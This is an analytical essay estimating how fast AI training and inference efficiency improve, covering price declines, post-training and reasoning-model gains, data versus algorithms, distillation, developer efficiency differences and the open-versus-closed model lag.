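Mock AIME: 2.5 × 1.43 × 3.3 ≈ 11.7

On the mathematics test, a price fall of nearly 12x a year is therefore compatible with algorithmic progress of just over 3x a year. The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, but a 30% improvement lowers costs by 23%, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives algorithmic progress of 3.5x and 3.6x a year.

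The choice of models has a bigger effect on the result. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that were worse and more expensive than earlier ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2x a year. After the hardware adjustment this became 0.85x, which would mean algorithms had got slightly worse. They argue that developers also optimise models for speed and for abilities the test doesn't cover. That is a good reason to prefer the cheapest models at each level, but the 3x figure then describes the best available deals, not the typical model.

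Their evidence from energy use is weaker than it looks. They compare their figure of 3x a year with another study's finding that energy efficiency rose 3.1x from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, but that rise took two years, which is only about 1.8x a year.

The remaining 3x also reflects more than a reduction in the number of operations. Software that keeps chips busier lowers the price of using an open-weight model, and so would any further fall in hosting companies' profits. Developers can also make a small model more capable by distilling a larger one into it. The 3x is a reasonable estimate of how fast models become cheaper to run for reasons other than hardware, but it does not confirm Ho and colleagues' similar rate for training.

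### Why prices fall fastest at first

An Epoch AI analysis of prices from April 2023 to March 2025 found that the price per token for the same performance had fallen by more than 10x, with large differences between tasks. *The Price of Progress* gives the range in that analysis as 10x to 1,000x a year. It attributes its own lower numbers to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaving out the first year of the market, and including almost ten times as many models for each test.

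A newer Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), also measures the lowest cost of reaching given scores, using five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 13x a year, ranging from 7–10x for games to 16–19x for mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Altman's claim of more than 10x a year is therefore well supported as a claim about prices, although this evidence does not go back to mid-2020, when his five-year period begins.

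The average combines very different rates. The cost of matching a score falls at a rate of 75x a year when a model first reaches it, and at 4.7x a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two points, the cost falls about 45x in the first year and 11x in the second. *The Price of Progress* found a similar contrast, with costs falling 31x a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x a year for the lowest.

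Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up and the technology improves. Early prices are also high because a developer trying to set a record has little reason to economise. It may run its largest model for as long as the model keeps improving, as OpenAI seems to have done with the o3 preview. Once a problem has been solved, developers can look for a smaller model or a shorter line of reasoning that also solves it. The earliest of these steps often save the most.

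Measuring from the first model of a new kind therefore gives a high yearly rate. Altman's 1,000x figure is measured from the first reasoning model, and his 390x figure from a record-setting run by an unreleased one. Both figures can be correct even though the price of older capabilities is falling much more slowly. It would be unsafe to extend either rate into the future, and Altman has expressed doubt that OpenAI could repeat the thousandfold fall.

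Developers can also change their prices overnight. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80x a year. At the end of that period, on 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). If the $0.0004 reflects the new price, as the timing suggests, the fall had been only 145-fold the day before, or about 28x a year.

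Alongside the price cut, OpenAI mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped rewrite the software that runs its models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. That is a 1.25x reduction, while Luna's price fell 5x. The rest of the price cut may have come from other savings or from a lower profit margin, but OpenAI does not give a breakdown. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary commented that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, in which case prices can fall further than costs.

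### The cost of a finished task

Test scores are only a rough measure of what most customers want. *Building abundant intelligence* argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, supervision and errors. A cheap model that fails three times may cost more than an expensive one that succeeds on the first try. Nobody has a good long-term record of this cost.

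*The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, estimates the price of a completed task with a hedonic regression, a method economists use to separate changes in price from changes in quality. All of its intervals for the yearly change in price include zero, and the paper concludes that its data on tasks "cannot distinguish a rise from a fall".

The data are noisy and cover only 16 months. The counts of tokens per task all date from July or August 2026, but the calculation applies them to earlier months too, so 66% of the observations combine an older price with a later measurement of token use. If a provider changed a model during the period so that it used half as many reasoning tokens, the data would not show the saving. The result is therefore weak evidence against a steep fall in the cost of tasks. Still, it leaves Altman's figures for hard problems, which rest on one test or on no named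 test, without support from a broader record of completed tasks.

Changes to the software around a model can greatly affect this cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when engineers improved how the system kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context, the text a model can draw on at any moment. The model itself was unchanged, but it used one-sixth as many output tokens. If a provider made a similar sixfold saving and also cut its price per token fivefold, as OpenAI did for Luna, the cost of output tokens for each task would fall 30-fold without a new model, and the training compute needed for the model's capabilities would stay the same.

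Algorithmic progress can also leave prices level or higher, because a developer that finds a better training method can use it to build a more capable model and charge the same or more. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a model through its tests had stayed level or risen over time, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Those costs alone would show no progress. GPT-5.2 cost 1.4 times as much per token as GPT-5.1, and OpenAI released it on the same day that ARC Prize announced the 390-fold fall in cost per task.

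## Post-training, data and the years since 2023

Improvements in training may not show up in prices, and estimates of training compute are incomplete too. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and uses models released up to 2023. Later studies capture some of the gains from post-training, but Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Developers have their own records of what they spend on post-training and data and what they gain from it. An insider's figure could be higher than a public one because it covers more of the work.

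### What single techniques were worth in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. It measures each technique's compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique.

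One of their examples is a system for solving mathematical word problems. A model writes 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picks the best one. With this system, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters did better than the 175-billion-parameter version without it. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so on that test the technique helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

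| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
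| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900x at following instructions, nothing on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI summarizes the gains as usually 5x to 30x per technique. These are one-off gains, not yearly rates, and most apply to a narrow set of tasks. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They used scores from other papers, so they could often calculate only a lower limit, and they don't have high confidence in any individual figure.

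Davidson and colleagues could not determine the techniques' combined gain. Six techniques applied together to a coding model produced a gain of only about 6x. In another example, researchers trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit its most common answer. The voting raised the gain from 5x to 6x on one mathematics test, and from 5x to 12x on a test of science and mathematics knowledge. On a harder mathematics test, the calculated gain rose from 1,700x to 1,200,000x. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that their formula breaks down in those cases. A developer who multiplied the best published result for each technique could therefore get a very inaccurate total.

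### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimate the gain from that training as a multiple of pre-training compute. As in Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, they use a curve for OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much pre-training compute a GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. They assume OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, so they divide this estimate by the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

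The estimate is about 9x on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with competition mathematics problems and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the Claude pair, the estimates range from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for its reasoning models than for the models they came from.

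Some of this gain comes from the extra computation that a reasoning model uses when it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally, which would be about 3.2x each if the total is 10x. Extended thinking is expensive for the customer because it made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. Even without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

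The curve already includes some progress in pre-training methods, which creates an opposite bias that makes the estimated gain too low, as in the gpt-oss-20b comparison.

Converting the 10x gain into a yearly rate requires choosing a period, and there is no obvious choice. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and previewed o1 four months later. A tenfold gain works out to 1,000x a year if spread over four months, 3.2x over two years, and 2.2x over three. The longer periods make more sense if the switch to reasoning was a rare event, like the 10x discoveries that Amodei says companies occasionally make. Ho and Berg expected further large gains over the following year because the method was so new.

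### Anthropic's 3x a year for post-training

The main yearly estimate for post-training that Ho knows of comes from Anthropic. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts "the impact of post training enhancements" at "a further 3 x/year (informal estimate)". The company gives no reasoning for it. The footnote breaks down Anthropic's figure of 35x a year for the growth of effective compute:

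4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

The first two numbers come from Epoch AI, and the second is Ho and colleagues' estimate. Only the 3x is an insider claim. Anthropic could presumably have used its own records of pre-training efficiency, but it cited a public estimate instead.

The same Anthropic policy required new safety testing once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it did "not yet have a metric" for their effect.

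The guess mattered because Anthropic used the 35x figure to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. It set the threshold at two average years of progress in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000x. If post-training contributed 2x a year instead of 3x, the same calculation would give about 550x, and at 5x a year, about 3,500x.

Anthropic has since changed the definition. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the test is whether AI capabilities overall are improving at twice the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A footnote illustrates this with a hypothetical year in which compute grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, with no separate factor for post-training. The new definition doesn't depend on the old 3x figure, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has rejected the figure.

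### When 3 × 3 makes 9

Suppose reaching some score takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's methods. Better pre-training cuts this to 3 × 10²⁴, and better post-training lets a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach the same score, so efficiency has improved 9x in a year. Anthropic's inputs give 2.8 × 3, or 8.4x, close to Ho's guess of 10x a year for all training. An insider who says 9x and an academic who says 3x may therefore agree about pre-training, with only the insider counting post-training as well.

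Multiplying an estimate of algorithmic progress by a separate figure for post-training is wrong if the estimate already includes post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* bases its central estimate of 6x on the test scores of finished models, so multiplying it by 3 would count some of the gains twice. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x excludes post-training, so it can be multiplied without this double counting.

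Multiplying the two 3x gains is also wrong if each is a saving on that stage's own compute. If pre-training and post-training each use half of a developer's compute and both come to need a third as much, the total falls 3x, not 9x. xAI's claim of 6x for reinforcement learning seems to be a saving of this kind, whereas a compute-equivalent gain measures how much pre-training a better post-training method replaces.

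Both factors must also apply to the same task. A post-training method that gives a 3x gain in mathematics but none in translation leaves the total for translation unchanged at 3x. An experiment on data and model design also found that two improvements can overlap.

### How much of the progress is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. Millidge also cites Microsoft's small Phi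 models, which were trained heavily on synthetic data.

Millidge calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes", and the comparison does not isolate data quality. Qwen3's dataset is also larger, so a model of the same size takes more compute to train. Some of Qwen3's advantage therefore comes from ordinary scaling.

He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and buy copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise tasks. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

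Spending on this scale suggests that developers find better data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. Efficiency rates also leave out the cost of the data. If a developer spends $200 million on expert-written examples that cut its computing bill from $300 million to $100 million, its training efficiency triples but its total cost stays the same.

Millidge proposed testing directly where the gains come from by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. The experimenters chose a typical open model recipe and a typical public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered selection from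 the whole web. The experimenters trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0x and the newer recipe 3.7x. This supports Millidge, at least for small models. Multiplying the two gains gives 44x, which overstates their combined effect about threefold. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years.

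The result is surprising because the experimenters also found that the two effects were mostly independent. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. One possible reason is that gaining a test point takes more compute at some score levels than at others, so gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply in compute. The measurements are also noisy.

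The split could be very different for commercial models. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, two million times the largest budget in the experiment. Strict filtering tends to help small models more than large ones, which can also learn from lower-quality text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also points out that newer designs matter partly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear as a saving in small runs. The experiment left out synthetic data and post-training, which make up much of what Millidge had in mind.

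### What distillation leaves out

In the usual calculation, DistilBERT reduces training compute by about 33x, because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the larger model that DistilBERT learned from. Including BERT brings the total to 103% of the original compute.

The right figure depends on whether the larger model would have existed anyway. If a developer trains a large model with 100 units of compute and distils ten small models from it with 3 units each, the total is 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 units. Training all ten separately with the original method would take 1,000 units, so the saving is 7.7x. For a company that can use somebody else's large model, the saving is close to the full 33x.

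The omitted compute can be very large. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of subjects. Davidson and colleagues credit this technique with a gain of about 10x. Training Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and by the estimate above, training GPT-4 took roughly 240 times as much.

The same question applies to DeepSeek-V3, the model in Amodei's cost calculation. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of its reasoning model R1, which it had built on V2.5. The compute for V3's training run does not include the work on that early version of R1. A fair comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need the same information about Anthropic's models, which Anthropic has not published.

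Distillation cannot by itself raise the highest capability reached so far, but it may affect the best models that companies release. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, an estimate based on o3's own training compute would make OpenAI's methods look more efficient than they were.

### Faster capability growth since 2024

Even a correct estimate for the years to 2023 could be too low for later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability and tested how well they predicted the results of later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many test scores), METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best, starting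 with a jump and then rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

A later analysis by Epoch AI found that since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Capability can grow faster without faster algorithmic progress, because it also rises when developers train with more compute or let models compute for longer when answering. Reasoning models brought several of these changes within a few months, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

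A rough calculation shows what happens if training efficiency gets all the credit. Suppose the 6 points a year came from Anthropic's two inputs for pre-training, 4.2x a year for compute and 2.8x for efficiency, or 11.8x together. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, 14 points a year requires

11.8^(14/6) ≈ 315x a year

With training compute still growing 4.2x, efficiency would have to improve 75x a year, more than even the higher of Scher's catch-up figures. Longer reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference. The slope of the line may also have changed, because compute spent on reasoning training can raise scores more than the same amount spent on pre-training.

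Larger training runs poorly explain at least one important improvement, the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 150.0 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Edelman, Denain and colleagues concluded in a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

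Reasoning training also took much less additional compute to raise scores on the index. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than the original GPT-4, after about two years of work and, by Interconnects' estimate, with ten times as much training compute. The full version of o1 scored 13 points more than GPT-4o, and reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

OpenAI therefore got more capability from less training compute, which is algorithmic progress in the usual sense, even if some of the gain came from longer answers that customers paid for. But OpenAI may have been able to make this gain only once. Post-training took little compute at first because developers had done so little of it, and it takes much more as they scale it up. Edelman and colleagues expected that GPT-6 would probably not again use less compute than its predecessor.

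A study of models up to 2023 could not include this change, but an insider speaking in 2025 had seen it. The change would justify an estimate above 2.8x for recent years, but it does not explain Amodei's 4x in particular, because he did not say how much of that figure came from post-training.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Nearly all the evidence since 2023 comes from tests, and developers may train their models to do well on those tests in ways that help little on other tasks. In that case, the compute needed for a given score would fall faster than the compute needed for useful work. This concern is serious if Millidge is right, because he thinks the new data improves models largely by resembling the tasks that people measure.

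Epoch AI's results partly fit that concern. The three measures that showed a speed-up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

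Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 90% of the tests they examined, usually by more than 5 percentage points. They saw little improvement in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg caution that test designers tend to choose tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks that suit reasoning models best.

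Scher faced the same objection in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A reader thought the result was too high because later models were more likely to have been tuned to the tests, to have seen the questions in training, and to have had reasoning training. Scher agreed that the first two were important limitations. He did not see why reasoning training should count against the result, since better training methods are algorithmic progress. He allowed a possible exception where one model uses much more computation to answer than the other.

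Ho thinks that tuning models to tests should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks. He admits that he can't quantify the effect. The AI forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson have used similar arguments to lower the efficiency rates in their own models.

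## Whether unpublished techniques can explain the gap

Public estimates of algorithmic progress will be too high if developers tune their models to the tests, but they could be too low because frontier developers keep many of their methods secret. Outsiders who study only published methods may miss part of the progress, and an insider's estimate might be higher because it includes that part.

### A constant lead and a growing one

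A developer's private lead is the factor by which its methods are more efficient than the best published ones. Suppose a developer needed a fifth of the compute that published methods needed in 2023, and still needs a fifth in 2026. It got more out of its compute in every one of those years. But if published methods improved 3x a year over that time, so did the developer's, and an outsider who looked only at published methods would still get the right rate. More generally,

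private rate = public rate × yearly growth of the lead

For a true rate of 10x a year to look like 3x, the lead has to grow by a factor of 10/3 every year. Over three years that is

(10 / 3)³ ≈ 37

By then, a developer that started level with published methods would need 1/37 of the compute those methods require, and one that started 5x ahead would need 1/185.

| True yearly rate | Rate outsiders see | Growth in the lead over three years |
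|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 6x | 3x | 8x |
| 10x | 6x | 4.6x |
| 10x | 3x | 37x |

Unpublished techniques could therefore easily explain the difference between Amodei's 4x and Ho and colleagues' 2.8x. They would have to account for far more progress to explain a difference between 10x and 3x.

A lead can also jump once and then stop growing. If a private discovery worth 5x arrives in a year when published methods improve 3x, the developer's rate for that year is 15x. If the lead then stays the same for two more years, the average over the three years is about 5x a year. A figure an insider gives after a good year may therefore be correct, but the rate may not last.

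### How closed models enter public estimates

Outsiders can measure the effect of a method without knowing what it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the test scores of closed models, which the public can use but not download. If OpenAI trains such a model with a secret technique, the technique raises its score. The paper's central estimate of 6x a year can therefore include the effects of secret methods, if they were used in a released model whose compute outsiders can estimate.

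That last condition often fails. In the data it published with a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI gives no training compute for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative". Overestimating every closed model's compute by the same factor would not change the yearly rate. But an outsider who guesses a model's compute from its performance may mistake a better method for a larger training run.

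Missing models distort the measured rate of progress when they are missing from only part of the period. Suppose closed developers are always 3x ahead and everyone improves 4x a year, or 16x in two years. If the record starts with a closed model and ends with an open one, the measured gain is 16 / 3, or about 2.3x a year. In the reverse case, it is 48x, or about 6.9x a year. An underestimate is plausible for language models, because OpenAI published the size and training data of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4.

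In catch-up estimates, a missing model can instead make progress look too fast. If the first model to reach a score was efficient but has no compute figure, the record starts with a less efficient model, which exaggerates the later fall in compute.

### Estimating each developer's efficiency

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested whether some developers get more out of the same compute than others. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and fitted the equation

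ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The equation has separate terms for three release periods, ten major developers and three groups of other developers. The residual is whatever these terms and compute leave unexplained for each model. Because the equation allows developers to differ in efficiency, it drops the assumption that Whitfill criticised.

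The fitted β is 0.789. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into a compute multiplier. The last period's effect, relative to the first, is 0.692, so

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Matching a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first period, which ended in September 2023, as in the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the shared progress was about 3.5x a year.

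That agrees well with other public estimates, but the result is fragile. The multiplier had already reached 7.8x in the middle period, so the equation shows no shared progress after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives 2.2x, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. When Mertens and colleagues split those models at the median compute, their coefficients imply 1.7x for the smaller half and about 51x, or 11x a year, for the larger half. The 51x comes from only 61 models and a much lower β, which makes every multiplier larger. The paper therefore can't settle whether the field improves at 3x or 10x a year.

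The developer effects convert in the same way. The table compares each major developer with small developers.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft | About 60x | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23x | Yes |
| xAI | 13x | No |
| OpenAI | 10x | No |
| Anthropic | 9x | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7x | Yes |
| Google | 6x | Yes |
| Meta | 5x | No |
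| DeepSeek | 2.3x | No |

Efficiency clearly differs between some developers, but the companies with the most capable models do not have the largest advantages. The central estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are only 1.2 to 1.9 times that for Alibaba, which lets anyone download most of its models. OpenAI's estimate is also very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2x to 550x.

"Secret sauce" is a loose term because it covers good data, engineering skill and the use of larger models as teachers, whether or not the developer keeps these secret. Microsoft's heavy use of synthetic data in its Phi models, for instance, is public knowledge.

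Differences within a company can be just as large. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics test. Compute explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%, while the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of the same base model, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 separately developed models would.

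### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues then broke down two changes over the period. The best score rose from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (GPT-4.5), and the compute a major developer needed to score at least 15% fell from that of Google's Flan-UL2 to that of Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The contributions are in log-odds, the units on the left-hand side of the equation.

| Contribution | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
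|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute rose about 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than the whole gain. The paper concludes that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance. Below the frontier, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, and shared progress and developer differences contributed about equally. With smaller developers included, the fall in compute was close to 8,000-fold. The developer contribution of +0.8 arises because the later model came from Nvidia, which has a higher efficiency estimate than Google, and does not mean that any company's lead grew.

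The frontier result depends on doubtful compute figures. The figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), comes from a website whose estimates Mertens and colleagues themselves call very uncertain. Interconnects estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be near 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 20 times lower. At the same β, the lower figure would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.9, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look unusually inefficient.

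Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's figures. DeepSeek-V3 became the best model, and compute still contributed the most, at 1.5. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 × 10^24. They seem to have counted all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion, about one-eighteenth of them, for each token. With Epoch AI's figure, V3 took about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute contributes only about 0.5. The rise from 30.2% to V3's 73.2% is 1.8 in log-odds, so most of it would then come from better methods and data. These numbers are rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, but they cast doubt on the claim that frontier progress comes mostly from scale.

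The paper also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. When they are included, frontier progress appears to depend less on scale. The paper's most important limit here is that it gives each developer one efficiency level for the whole period. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let those levels change over time, so any growth in a developer's lead would end up in the residuals. They found that efficiency differs between developers but could not test whether those differences grow, as they must for the secrecy hypothesis to hold.

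### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models allow a rough test of whether the best closed developers are steadily increasing their lead in efficiency. If they were, open models should take longer and longer to match closed ones.

Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule requiring the open model's central score to be higher, the lag was six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

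A four-month lag amounts to an efficiency gap of 1.6x (4^(4/12)) if efficiency improves 4x a year, and 2.2x if it improves 10x a year.

| Lag | Gap at 4x a year | Gap at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 4 months | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 6 months | 2.0x | 3.2x |
| 7 months | 2.2x | 3.8x |

This assumes that the open model used as much training compute as the closed model it matched. On the same assumption, a 37-fold gap at 10x a year would mean a lag of about 19 months. Even the longer lags in the table are much shorter than that.

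The lag between open and closed models has not grown steadily either. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the WeirdML programming tasks, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, found that an open model released by June 2026 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

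Some specialised tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. If the lag grew from three months to seven, the lead would have roughly doubled at 10x a year. But the longer lags come from narrower tests, so part of the difference may reflect what the tests measure.

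### What the lag can hide

Open developers can match closed ones without equally good methods, for example through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho calculates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens that way. If distillation reduces compute 3x, a four-month lag would correspond to a gap in the underlying methods of about 5x if algorithmic progress is 4x a year, or 6.5x if it is 10x a year.

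Extra compute can also make up for weaker methods, but the available figures suggest that some open developers used less. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index, against GPT-5's 150.0. Its estimated training compute was about 11 times lower. Normal algorithmic progress over that interval would account for a factor of 1.9 at a rate of 4x a year, or 3.0 at 10x a year. The remaining factor of four to six is more likely to come from distillation, tuning to tests or an error in the speculative compute figure for GPT-5 than from Moonshot's methods being well ahead of OpenAI's.

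Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag between open and closed models may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release. At 10x a year, six months of unreleased progress would multiply the private lead by 3.2.

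But tuning to tests is unlikely to explain all of the catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue.

These distortions make the size of the private lead very uncertain, but they too can hide growth in the lead only if they grow themselves. A constant 3x saving from distillation hides 3x of the lead throughout, and a steady four-month lag at 10x a year accounts for the same 2.2x at the start and at the end. To hide a 37-fold increase in the lead over three years, distillation, extra compute, test tuning and unreleased models would together have to hide 37 times as much at the end as at the start. Distillation may well have become more useful as closed models improved, but nobody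 has shown an increase of that size.

### Experiment budgets and fast followers

The best argument for a growing lead is that the largest companies can use more compute for research. Ho reports that AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, and that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with more compute can test more ideas and find out which ones still work in large models. Ho also notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

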